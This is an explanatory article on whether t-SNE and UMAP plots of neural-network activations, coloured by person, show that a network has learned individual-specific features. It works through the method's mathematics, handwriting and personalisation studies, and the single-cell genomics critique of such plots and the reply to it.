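# Whether t-SNE Plots Can Show That a Neural Network Has Learned Features of Individual People

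## What the claim says and how a t-SNE plot is made

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, is a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat scatterplot. It gives each item in a dataset a position in the plane so that items with similar measurements end up close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method and tried it on, among other things, handwritten digits and photographs of faces. Machine-learning researchers now also use it to look inside neural networks.

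One kind of picture recurs in that work. Each dot represents something a person did, its colour shows who did it, and the dots of each colour form a separate cluster. In the caption or the text beside it, the researchers conclude that the network has learned what is particular to each person. Whether the picture supports that conclusion is disputed.

An early example comes from *Learning recurrent representations for hierarchical behavior modeling*, in which Eyjolfsdottir, Branson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on unlabelled handwriting, recorded as pen strokes on a smart whiteboard. The network's only task was to predict the pen's next movement. They then ran t-SNE on the network's internal states and coloured the points by writer. The colours separated very well at the top level of the part that generates predictions, but not at the low levels. They captioned the figure "The network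 discovers writer identity at the highest level".

Other examples come from recommender systems. *PERSCEN* (2025), which describes a model that matches users with items, plots ten randomly sampled users of an advertising platform, with a shape for each user and a colour for each of four scenarios (here, levels of city). According to the paper, the results "clearly demonstrate" that the model captures what individual users want. The paper also counts it in the model's favour that the points of two users in different scenarios nearly coincide, which it takes as a sign of similar preferences. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) treats tighter local grouping in a t-SNE plot as a sign that its user representations are more discriminative.

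Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) drew the same inference about a personalised language model in *Latent Personal Memory*. They gave each of 20 users a private block of 32 trainable vectors, which condition a frozen language model on that user's history. They plotted the vectors with UMAP, a close relative of t-SNE, and found a well-separated cluster for each user. They took this to suggest that the vectors capture "user-specific behavioral structure". However, they trained each user's vectors only on that user's conversations, which makes separate clusters less surprising.

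Some papers claim less. *DTAMLP* (2026), a paper on a recommender that works from browsing sessions, colours its t-SNE plot by the next item in the session. It describes the better separation as consistent with its claim but "not a formal proof". In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) use the term "class separability investigation" for judging from coloured points how distinct the classes are, and list it among the tasks for which t-SNE and UMAP are unsuitable.

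### From behaviour to activations

The plot starts from interaction sequences. Each is an ordered record of what one person or agent did, such as clicks, moves in a game, pen strokes, or turns in a conversation. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) writes a person's record as a matrix, with one row per interaction and one column per observable feature. In the handwriting study, the three columns are how far the pen moved sideways, how far it moved up or down, and whether it was touching the board.

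A neural network passes such a record through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, from the output of the layer before it. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one step at a time, and at each step a layer also uses its previous activation to compute a new one. Researchers can plot all of these activations, as Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues did, or only one per sequence.

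An individual-specific feature is information in the activations that distinguishes one person from others and persists across that person's sessions and tasks. It need not appear as a single tight group of points. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* models each person as a mixture of a few behavioural modes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and each interaction comes from one mode. Two people can share every mode and differ only in their weights. In that model, the weights are specific to the person, and a person's interactions may well fall into several groups that also contain other people's interactions.

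Suppose 20 people use a film-streaming service. A network trains on their clicks to predict the next click, and it never receives anyone's name. Each person has 30 interaction sequences, one per visit. A researcher saves the activations of one 64-unit layer after the last click of each visit, which gives 600 points, each a list of 64 numbers. The researcher runs t-SNE on these points, colours them by person, and sees 20 separate clusters in the plot.

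### How t-SNE places the points

The algorithm starts by turning distances into probabilities. Write $x_i$ for the activation of sequence $i$. For every other sequence $j$, t-SNE computes the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour, if it picked neighbours in proportion to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve centred on $x_i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

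Here $\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve. The width carries an index because each point gets its own. The user sets a single number, the perplexity, and for each point the algorithm searches for the width at which

$$2^{H(P_i)} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

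$H$ is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. If all the probability is spread evenly over 30 neighbours, the perplexity is 30. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) describes perplexity as a guess about how many close neighbours each point has, and shows that changing it can change the plot a good deal.

As an example of the search, suppose point $i$ has three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the user has asked for a perplexity of 2.

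| Distance from $i$ | Probability at width 1 | Probability at width 1.156 | Probability at width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.727 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.237 | 0.334 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.179 |
| Resulting perplexity | 1.72 | 2.00 | 2.79 |

At width 1, the nearest neighbour gets four fifths of the probability, which is too concentrated. At width 2, the probability is spread too evenly. The search settles at about 1.156. If all three distances double, the search doubles the width and the probabilities stay the same. Only relative distances affect the probabilities, so a point in a sparse region has the same effective number of neighbours as a point in a dense one.

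Because the widths differ, $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ usually differ as well. The next step averages them into one number per pair:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

With 600 sequences, $2n$ is 1,200. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this form to handle outliers. An activation far from all the others might not be a likely neighbour of any of them, but its own neighbour probabilities still sum to 1. The joint probabilities of its pairs therefore always sum to more than 1/1,200, which is enough for its position in the plot to matter.

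The algorithm then needs a matching set of similarities for the plane. Write $y_i$ for the position of sequence $i$ on the page. The similarity of two positions is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This is a Student-t curve, which gives the method its "t", and it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. At distance 3, the term $(1 + 9)^{-1}$ is 0.1, while the Gaussian term $\exp(-9)$, which an earlier version of the method used in the plane, is about 0.0001. The slower decline addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. A plane has too little room for all the moderately distant pairs. For example, 65 points can all be the same distance apart in 64 dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Under the Gaussian version, many weak attractions pulled the points together in the middle. With the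 Student-t curve, a moderate distance between activations can become a large distance on the page without adding much to the error that t-SNE minimizes, which partly explains the white gaps between islands.

What remains is to make the two sets of similarities agree. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of scoring how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

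$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Placing two sequences with similar activations far apart on the plot adds a large penalty, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small. Placing two sequences with very different activations side by side adds only a small one, because a small $p_{ij}$ multiplies the logarithm. The method therefore gives most weight to keeping close neighbours together.

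No formula gives the best layout directly. The algorithm places the points somewhere and improves their positions by gradient descent, that is, by many small moves in the direction that lowers $C$. In the streaming example it adjusts 1,200 coordinates, two for each sequence. The slope of the cost with respect to one position is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$$

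The points move as if a spring connected every pair. The spring pulls two points together when $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, which means they are too far apart for their similarity, and pushes them apart when $q_{ij}$ is larger.

Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 rounds, which they called early exaggeration. The stronger attractions pull natural groups into tight clusters with empty space around them, so the clusters can move past one another into a better overall arrangement. Current software exaggerates more. *TSNE* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, defaults to a factor of 12 for the first 250 rounds and a perplexity of 30, which is about the number of sequences each person has in the streaming example.

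The original method started with the points scattered at random near the centre, while scikit-learn now starts from a PCA layout. The starting layout matters because the function t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, which are layouts that no small move can improve, and different starts can lead to different minima.

The t-SNE objective function depends only on distances between points, so rotating the finished plot doesn't change the function's value, and the plot's horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found papers that nonetheless label the axes "TSNE1" and "TSNE2" or add grid lines.

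t-SNE does not use the names in its calculation. Van der Maaten and Hinton used class labels only to pick colours and symbols after the layout was complete. The fitting function in scikit-learn accepts labels, but its documentation marks them as "Ignored". If the researcher with the streaming data shuffled the 20 names among the 600 points, every dot would stay where it was and only the colours would change. So when islands and colours match, the match must come from the activations, barring chance, and this gives the plot whatever weight it has as evidence. The network's training, however, can use identity. In the work of Das and colleagues, the user's identity determined which vectors each training step changed, before anyone drew a plot.

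### PCA, UMAP and the silhouette score

Two other methods are used to make the same kind of figure. One is principal component analysis (PCA), a linear projection onto the directions along which the data vary most. Each axis of a PCA plot is a fixed weighted sum of the 64 numbers, and the plot is reported with the share of the total variation it shows, which can be small. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) includes a blurry PCA plot of Wikipedia paragraphs in which the two axes together cover less than 7% of the variance. Groups that differ only along a fifth or tenth direction overlap in such a plot, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* rates PCA as a poor tool for finding clusters, though many people use it for that.

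Like t-SNE, UMAP works from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. Its clusters look more compact, which de Bodt and colleagues attribute to its stronger attractive forces relative to its repulsive ones. Tighter islands in a UMAP plot therefore don't show that the activations are better separated. PCA also has a practical advantage over standard t-SNE, because new sequences can be projected onto existing PCA axes. Standard t-SNE doesn't learn a rule for computing positions, so there is no straightforward way to add a 601st visit to a finished plot.

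Researchers who want a number to go with the picture often use the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. For sequence $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the same person's other 29 sequences. Let $b(i)$ be the average distance to the 30 sequences of another person, taking whichever of the 19 others gives the smallest average. Then

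$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

A sequence with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ scores 1/3. The score for the whole dataset is the average over all 600 sequences. Scores run from -1 to 1; values near zero mean hardly any separation, and negative values mean that the groups overlap. The formula can be applied to either the 64-number activations or the two plot coordinates, and the two scores can be very different. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data whose own score is as close to zero as one likes. A silhouette score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it states which points were used.

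### Four claims in one caption

The conclusion that "the network has learned individual features" follows from a t-SNE plot only if four things are true, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

1. The clusters exist in the activations. The 20 islands on the page have to correspond to 20 groups among the lists of 64 numbers. Labels give no guarantee of this: Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Classes are Not Clusters*, point out that one labelled class can break up into several clusters and that several classes can merge into one. A failure here undercuts the argument from the plot but leaves the conclusion open. A person's identity might sit in three of the 64 numbers while the other 61 vary with the films on offer that day. The distances would then mostly reflect the films, and the plot would show no islands by person although the information was there.

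2. Training produced them. People can differ so much in the raw data that any reasonable processing keeps them apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton applied t-SNE to 400 photographs of 40 people, coloured by identity, and the map did much better than rival methods at bringing out the individuals. No neural network took part; the input was pixel values, which PCA had reduced to 30 numbers per photograph. If one of the 20 streaming customers watches nothing but Korean dramas, that person's visits may form an island in the click records themselves, before the network has learned anything.

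3. They follow the person. Something that merely varies along with the person could be responsible. *On the Mechanisms of Collaborative Learning in VAE Recommenders* (2025) shows t-SNE plots of film viewers with roughly 5, 50 or 350 recorded interactions. Under one training setting the three groups came out cleanly separated, by amount of activity alone. Suppose each of the 20 customers had a typical number of clicks per visit. Colouring by person would then produce tidy islands even if the layer encoded only the length of the visit, and a customer who started making longer visits would move to someone else's island.

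4. The network uses them. A layer can carry information that the later layers ignore, so a difference between people in the activations need not make any difference to the predictions. Finding out takes an intervention, which means changing part of the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues did this for letters of the alphabet. While their network was generating handwriting, they forced the unit for a chosen letter to 1 and the units for all other letters to 0, and the network wrote that letter more often. The equivalent for writer identity would be to push the activations from one writer's region towards another's and see whether the handwriting changes style. A t-SNE plot cannot stand in for that experiment, because it shows only where the activations lie and nothing of what the network did with them.

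## The case for reading per-person clusters as evidence

t-SNE never uses the customers' names when it places the dots. If the names in the streaming example had nothing to do with the activations, a dot's nearest neighbour would belong to the same customer about 5% of the time (29 of the other 599 dots do). In a plot with 20 cleanly separated clusters, one per customer, the figure is close to 100%. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A researcher can confirm this by shuffling the names a thousand times and counting how often the shuffled names fit the layout as well as the real ones do.

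The match between clusters and names also partly answers the common worry that t-SNE draws gaps where the data have none. Suppose the 600 activations formed one continuous cloud and t-SNE split it into 20 pieces. Because t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, the pieces would match the 20 customers only if neighbours in the cloud mostly belonged to the same customer. The gaps would be false, but the activations would still be arranged by person. Clusters that match the names are therefore much better evidence than clusters alone. Mathematicians have also proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are sufficiently well separated in the original data.

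None of this explains where the sorting came from, since the customers may already differ in the raw click records. Researchers usually respond by comparing t-SNE plots of the click records, each layer, and a second network, all made with the same settings, 600 visits and colours. If t-SNE tended to produce clusters regardless of the data, that would affect all of these plots, so it can't easily explain why the customers mix in the first layer's plot and separate in the third's.

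Such a comparison detects a change in how prominent identity is. A layer that computes its activation only from the layer below can't add information about the customer, but it can shrink the differences between visits that come from the films and enlarge those that come from the customer, until the customer largely determines which visits are neighbours. On this view, that rearrangement is a large part of what learning a feature means.

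The argument is strongest when the training task doesn't directly require the network to tell people apart. Clusters are much less surprising in a network trained on identity labels or trained to predict personal traits. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025), for example, describes a network built to infer the preferences of an agent's teammates.

### Writer identity in a network that predicts pen movements

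The handwriting study by Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues comes closest to meeting these conditions. It used data from 45 of the 195 writers in IAM-OnDB, a collection of whiteboard handwriting, for a total of about 1.5 million time steps. The researchers had marked individual letters by hand for ten of the 45. They rescaled the pen's movements for each writer to remove differences in writing speed, but they didn't correct for letter size, slant or other aspects of style, so the input still contained plenty of clues to who was writing.

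Their network has two stacks of three layers, with 200 units in each layer. The first stack takes in the pen's movement and passes information upwards. The second passes information back down and ends in a prediction of the next movement. Write $u_t^l$ for the activation of layer $l$ in the first stack at time step $t$, and $d_t^l$ for the activation of the matching layer in the second stack. Away from the top and bottom, the layers compute

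$$u_t^l = f(u_t^{l-1},\, u_{t-1}^l), \qquad d_{t+1}^l = f([u_t^l,\, d_{t+1}^{l+1}],\, d_t^l)$$

Here $f$ is a gated recurrent unit, a standard component that learns how much of its previous activation to keep. The square brackets join two lists of numbers into one. The researchers call the term $u_t^l$ in the second equation a diagonal connection. It connects each layer of the first stack directly to the layer at the same height in the second stack, one time step later.

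The next pen movement depends heavily on the last few. Diagonal connections let that fine detail cross from one stack to the other at the bottom, so the upper layers can track things that change slowly. Without them, the detail has to go all the way up the first stack and down the second, so every layer has to carry it.

For each component of the movement, the network predicts probabilities for 51 bins of possible values, and training penalises it for giving the correct bin a low probability. Training used windows of 50 time steps. A letter takes about 20 steps, so a window covers only two or three letters, which is not much to judge a person's style by. But the network could also use older context. Eyjolfsdottir (2017), in a thesis that covers the same work, explains that each window started from the activation the network had computed for that moment on its previous pass through the data,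 instead of from zero.

For the plots, the researchers trained a version without any letter labels. They ran t-SNE on the time steps for each layer separately and coloured the layouts in three ways:

- By stroke length, the points clustered well at the low levels but not at the high ones.
- By letter, they clustered best in the middle and top layers of the first stack.
- By writer, they clustered extremely well in the top layer of the second stack but not at the low levels.

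This pattern is better evidence than the writer plot would be on its own. If t-SNE made any colouring look clustered, stroke length would also have clustered in the top layer, and writers would have clustered in the bottom one. All the layers have the same number of units, so a difference in dimension can't explain the result.

The researchers then removed the diagonal connections, which makes the network close to an ordinary six-layer recurrent network. They found no layer that represented writer identity. Both networks learned from the same handwriting, so differences between writers in the raw data can't fully explain the clusters in the first network.

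A t-SNE plot can't establish Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues' conclusion that the second network "did not learn to represent writer identity in any of its hidden states". They say that every layer of that network has to carry stroke detail. If stroke detail dominates the distances between activations, a plot can fail to show identity even when some units encode it. The safer conclusion is that the diagonal connections made identity prominent in the top layer.

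In the thesis, Eyjolfsdottir trained handwriting networks of many sizes, with and without diagonal connections. The average loss for predicting pen movement was 0.0565 with them and 0.0577 without, a difference of about 2%. These networks also learned to classify letters, so they aren't exactly the networks in the t-SNE plots. Still, two networks can apparently predict pen movement almost equally well while their t-SNE plots look completely different. Either the network without diagonal connections holds information about the writer in a form that t-SNE doesn't show, or knowing the writer helps only a little in predicting the next movement.

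In the same paper, the researchers also trained a smaller network, again without labels, on the movements of 10 male and 10 female fruit flies. In the plots, the sexes were very mixed in the network's input and output but well separated in the top layer of the second stack. Sex is a group trait, so this doesn't bear directly on individuals, but the fly figure includes the raw input for comparison, while the handwriting figure shows only the network's internal states. The comparison is a little unfair because an input point describes a single instant, whereas an activation can summarise many, so averaging a fly's recent movements might separate the sexes to some extent too.

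The handwriting study's main weakness is its data. The subset has 45 writers and 45 documents, which implies one document per person. If the top layer's activation changes slowly, time steps from the same document will stay close together whoever wrote them. A second document from each writer, written on another day, would have shown whether the clusters correspond to writers or to documents. The paper also leaves its quantitative measurement of the clustering to supplementary material and doesn't test whether a classifier could recognise the writers in new text.

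The best example for this view is still a network whose top layer came out arranged by writer, or at least by document, although nobody gave it the writers' names or trained it to tell them apart. The top layer of a close variant was not arranged this way.

### Three recent plots of users

Recent papers on personalisation use the same kind of figure, usually with a weaker design behind it. Examples include Das and colleagues, *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, and *PersonaAgent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a language-model agent that adapts to each user. The table ranks the four studies by how far the plot alone would support a claim about individuals, from most to least.

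| Study | What one dot stands for | What the plot is compared with | How training treats identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyjolfsdottir and colleagues | One moment of one person's writing | Other layers, and a network without diagonal connections | Training doesn't use it |
| Das and colleagues | One of a user's 32 memory vectors | Similarity scores for four users | Each user's vectors learn only from that user's history |
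| *Bridging Textual Profiles* | One user | Plots for four other methods | The reward partly depends on telling users apart |
| Zhang and colleagues | One user | The starting template | Each user's text is rewritten from that user's history |

The plot in Das and colleagues has 32 points for each of 20 users, 640 in all, so it can at least show that a user's points belong together. However, each user's vectors were trained only on that user's history, so the same text shaped all 32. If the researchers had split one person's history in half and trained a separate block of vectors on each half, the two blocks might also have formed two clean clusters. If they had formed a single cluster instead, that would be good evidence of an individual-specific feature.

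The paper's accuracy results are stronger evidence than its plot. The researchers asked 589 multiple-choice questions that depend on what users had said in earlier conversations. Without those conversations in the prompt, the language model Qwen3-8B answered 48.2% correctly with the memory vectors and 44.3% with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights for each user. It answered 53.3% correctly when it could read the full history. This suggests that the vectors hold a useful amount of information about the users. A next step could be to give the model the wrong user's vectors and measure how far the accuracy falls.

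*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* presents BLUE. One language model writes a short profile of a shopper from past purchases and reviews, and a second model, whose weights stay fixed during this stage, turns the profile into a vector. Training rewards profiles whose vectors lie close to the next item the shopper chose and far from other items. It also rewards profiles that match that item better than other shoppers' profiles do.

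The paper's t-SNE figure compares BLUE with four other ways of producing profiles. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because every plot uses the same plotting method and the same model to produce the vectors. The plots cover similar regions overall, but BLUE's has "tighter local clusters and clearer separation across user groups". Each dot is one shopper, so a cluster is a group of shoppers, and those in a tighter cluster are harder to tell apart. That could well help a recommender, since people with similar tastes often want similar things. But it is evidence about shared preferences, and it counts slightly against the claim that the profiles capture individual-specific features.

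BLUE's ranking results make a stronger case for the profiles. The system ranked 100 candidates to predict a shopper's next item. For books, a category that the profile writer hadn't trained on, it put the right item in the top ten for 46.6% of shoppers with BLUE's profiles and 39.8% with profiles from the untrained model. Random ranking would give 10%. With the ten most recent interactions added to the profile, BLUE reached 51.6%, which fell to 41.2% when the researchers removed the vector-based reward.

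The plot in Zhang and colleagues provides the weakest evidence by itself. Their system gives each user a "persona", a set of instructions that the language model receives before every task. The system simulates the user's recent interactions, compares its answers with what the user did, and has a language model criticise and rewrite the persona accordingly. For a film-tagging task, the researchers converted the finished personas into vectors and plotted them with t-SNE. They describe the personas as "well-separated in the latent space" and take this to suggest that the procedure captures traits of individual users.

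A plot with one dot per user cannot show per-person clusters. Different texts nearly always have different vectors, and t-SNE pushes dots apart unless they are close neighbours. The dots would probably look well separated even if the personas differed only in incidental wording. To rule this out, the researchers could generate two personas for each user from different parts of the user's history and check whether each user's two dots land close together.

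They also report how much the personas of 100 users overlap, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Most pairs of different users score 0.4 or less. The scores on the diagonal of the matrix compare each persona with itself, so they would be 1.0 for any personas, though the researchers describe them as a sign of "self-consistency". The ablations, which removed parts of the system one at a time, are more informative. Accuracy on film tagging was 51.3% for the full system, 48.7% without the rewriting step, and 46.3% without the persona. The personas evidently help, but showing that they help because they fit the person would require a test that swapped them between users.

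### Distances read as differences between people

Several of these papers also interpret the distances between users. *PERSCEN* does so for two users whose points nearly coincide. Zhang and colleagues highlight three users in their plot and describe the personas of users A and B, who both like historical and classic films, as similar. They describe the persona of user C, who prefers science fiction, action and film adaptations of books, as clearly different. This is a reasonable description of the texts, but the researchers chose the three cases to illustrate the plot, so the cases can't also test it.

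As a test, Das and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 the full conversation histories of four of the 20 users and asked it to score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 4, on dimensions such as values, routines and style of communication. Users 2 and 4 had the highest mean score, 3.11, even though one talked about books and the other about films. The three pairs that included User 14 scored lowest, at 2.33, 2.22 and 1.89. User 14 was also the farthest from the other users in the UMAP plot.

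This check is sensible because the judge worked from the conversations and the plot came from the memory vectors, but it is very small. If one of the four people differs from the rest, all three of that person's pairs will tend to score low, and a random guess would identify that person a quarter of the time. The distance between far-apart clusters is also among the less reliable features of the plot, because UMAP works from close neighbours. A better test would score all 190 pairs of users and compare the scores with distances between the memory vectors themselves.

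## The case against drawing conclusions from t-SNE plots

The fullest case against t-SNE plots comes from single-cell genomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Researchers usually reduce the measurements to a few dozen dimensions with PCA, reduce those to two with t-SNE or UMAP, and colour the dots by cell type. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that this process distorts the data so badly that biologists shouldn't use the plots even for exploration. Their argument is partly geometric, which applies to any data, and partly based on measurements of cells.

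### Why a plane cannot keep equal distances

Because only three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, a flat plot must distort any larger set of equidistant points, and the distortion grows with their number. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between any two of $n$ points in a plane, and $D$ the largest. If all the distances were equal, $D/d$ would be 1. In the supplement to their paper, Chari and Pachter state a lower limit:

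$$\frac{D}{d} \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-2}{2}}$$

The reason is lack of room. If a disc of radius $d/2$ is drawn around each of the $n$ points, the discs don't overlap, because no two points are closer than $d$. Together they cover an area of $n\pi d^2/4$. No two points are more than $D$ apart, so the discs all lie inside a shape whose greatest width is $D + d$. No shape of that width has a larger area than a circle, which has area $\pi(D+d)^2/4$. Therefore $D/d \geq \sqrt{n} - 1$, which is at least as strict as the published limit.

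Suppose each of the streaming service's 20 customers forms a separate cluster in the activations, and every pair of clusters is equally far apart. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, the two most distant clusters must be more than three times as far apart as the two closest. A reader would wrongly conclude that some pairs of customers are much more alike than others.

Chari and Pachter also cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how few dimensions data can be compressed into while keeping all distances nearly right. For 10,000 cells and an error of at most 20%, they put the requirement at 1,842 dimensions. Many real datasets need fewer, because 1,842 is enough for any 10,000 points, however they are arranged. Activations of 64 numbers, for example, never need more than 64 dimensions. But the lemma does not guarantee that two dimensions are enough to keep the distances nearly right.

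### Distortion in plots of real cells

Chari and Pachter compared plots with the original gene measurements, on datasets of about 900 to 290,000 cells. For each cell, they measured the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard similarity) between its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and its 30 nearest in the plot. The average was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 cells, so the plots typically lost more than half of a cell's neighbours, even though these methods are mainly meant to keep neighbours together.

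The plots preserved the relative positions of whole cell types no better. For each cell type, the researchers ranked the other types by distance, once in the original data and once on the plot. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.4 or lower, and some were partly reversed. In one dataset of mouse embryos, the researchers also picked out more than 2.5 million small groups in which every cell was equally far from the others. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but the UMAP plot spread out both kinds of group in the same way.

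The finding most relevant to plots of people is that two colours can look more or less mixed in a plot than they are in the original dimensions. The embryo data combined cells from embryos that had developed inside and outside the womb, and software had adjusted the two sets to make them comparable. Chari and Pachter counted how many of each cell's nearest neighbours came from its own set. With one way of scaling the data, the two sets were well mixed in the original dimensions but looked more separate in the plot. With another, some populations that were completely unmixed in the original dimensions looked well mixed in the plot.

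The first result is less damaging than it sounds because UMAP doesn't use the labels, so it probably enlarged a weak difference that the data did contain. A plot of people could likewise make a slight difference between them look large. The second result is a false negative, since the plot failed to show a separation that the data contained. The same failure could explain why the handwriting network without diagonal connections showed no clusters by writer.

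Comparing plots can also mislead. Chari and Pachter used two programs to combine pancreas cells measured with different technologies. In the original dimensions, both programs mixed the cells to a similar degree. In the UMAP plots, one program appeared to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. Plots of two layers or two networks, like those in the handwriting study, could also differ even if both sets of activations separated people equally well.

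### The elephant

Chari and Pachter's best-known demonstration is a plot of cells in the shape of an elephant. They built a small neural network, which they called Picasso, that compresses each cell's gene measurements to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the measurements from them. The two numbers are the cell's position on the page. As Chari and Pachter explain in the supplement, training minimises a weighted sum:

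$$L = f\,L_{\text{shape}} + (1-f)\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The first term pairs every cell with its own point in a chosen shape and adds up the distances between the cells and their points. The second term penalises reconstruction errors. The user sets $f$, which controls how much the shape matters.

The researchers scored the elephant-shaped plot with two correlations. One compares the distances between the centres of cell types in the plot with the same distances in the original data. The other does this for the spread of cells within each type. On three datasets, the elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and on the second measure it beat them every time. The researchers concluded that the visible properties of such plots are arbitrary.

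The elephant is less arbitrary than it looks, because the reconstruction term still tends to keep similar cells near each other inside the outline. The demonstration shows convincingly that the overall shape of a plot can be meaningless, but it is much weaker evidence that the arrangement of cells within the shape is meaningless.

### The objection to exploratory use

Chari and Pachter also reject using the plot as a rough first look, because nobody knows in advance which properties of the data it will keep. A user who sees a gap between two groups can't tell whether it comes from the data or from the method. They think users resolve this uncertainty by adjusting the settings until the groups they already believe in appear. They recommend calculating the property of interest in the original dimensions and drawing a figure of that property alone. They would use a two-dimensional plot, if at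 all, only as a cartoon to illustrate a finished analysis.

A researcher might hope to see 20 clusters, one for each person. If they colour the points by person before choosing a perplexity, they can keep adjusting it until those clusters appear and then stop.

Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, takes a milder position. He considers UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but objects to presenting its plots as results, because few readers know how the method turns thousands of measurements into two coordinates. In his first example, he drew 100 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions. The data had no groups, but UMAP separated the points anyway, and it gave a different plot every time he reran the simulation.

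In *Is UMAP accurate?*, Oskolkov (2025) questioned whether UMAP was treating Irizarry's table of distances between points as 100-dimensional data in this example. He also doubted that 100 points were enough. In a February 2025 update, Irizarry made sure that the program read the table as distances, and he kept his conclusion. The example still shows that UMAP can split a small sample with no groups in it, but not how often this happens in larger samples.

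His second example uses real genetic data from Americans who identify as Puerto Rican or African American, with British, Spanish and Nigerian samples representing their European and West African ancestry. UMAP placed the Americans in two distinct clusters that roughly matched the two identities, though some people from each group fell in the other's cluster. In a PCA plot, the same people lay along a continuous range between the European and West African samples. The PCA plot alone wouldn't settle which plot is right, because PCA can hide real clusters. But a continuous range is what we would expect from the groups' history of mixed ancestry, which makes it much more likely that UMAP exaggerated the gap.

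A network might encode something continuous about its users, such as how adventurous their taste in films is. Its activations would then vary gradually from one user to the next, but a t-SNE plot of them might suggest a few separate types of people.

### The reply from Lause, Berens and Kobak

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, respond only to the elephant argument in Chari and Pachter's paper. They repeated the elephant comparison and got the same scores. They object that both correlations measure how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. A two-dimensional PCA plot scored best on these measures, although different cell types visibly overlapped in it. Biologists mostly want to know whether cell types form separate groups, and neither correlation measures that.

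They therefore added four other common measures. Two use each cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot. Accuracy is how often the cell's type can be predicted correctly from those neighbours, and recall is the share of them that are also among its ten nearest neighbours in the original data. The other two are the silhouette score and adjusted mutual information, which measures how well clusters found in the plot match the known types.

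| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and flat PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances and spreads | Similar to the elephant or worse | PCA best |
| Accuracy of neighbours' types | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Recall of original neighbours | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score | Higher by more than 0.3 | Lower |
| Adjusted mutual information | Higher by more than 0.25 | Lower |

A plot can have high accuracy and low recall at the same time. Suppose it put each streaming customer's 30 visits on a separate island and scattered them at random within it. If every visit's ten nearest neighbours in the activations belonged to the same customer, accuracy would be 100% and recall only about 34%. The plot would group the visits correctly but misrepresent nearly everything inside an island. Chari and Pachter's finding that t-SNE and UMAP lose most neighbours and Lause and colleagues' finding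 that the replacements are usually of the same type can therefore both be correct.

The reply refutes the claim that t-SNE and UMAP are no more faithful to the data than a plot shaped like an elephant. They do much better on the measures that correspond to what people look for in these plots. *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention* (Herring and Lister, 2025) argues that counting preserved neighbours is a poor way to measure structure, and proposes a graph-based measure instead. By that measure too, t-SNE and UMAP preserve the structure of cell data well, unlike arbitrary shapes.

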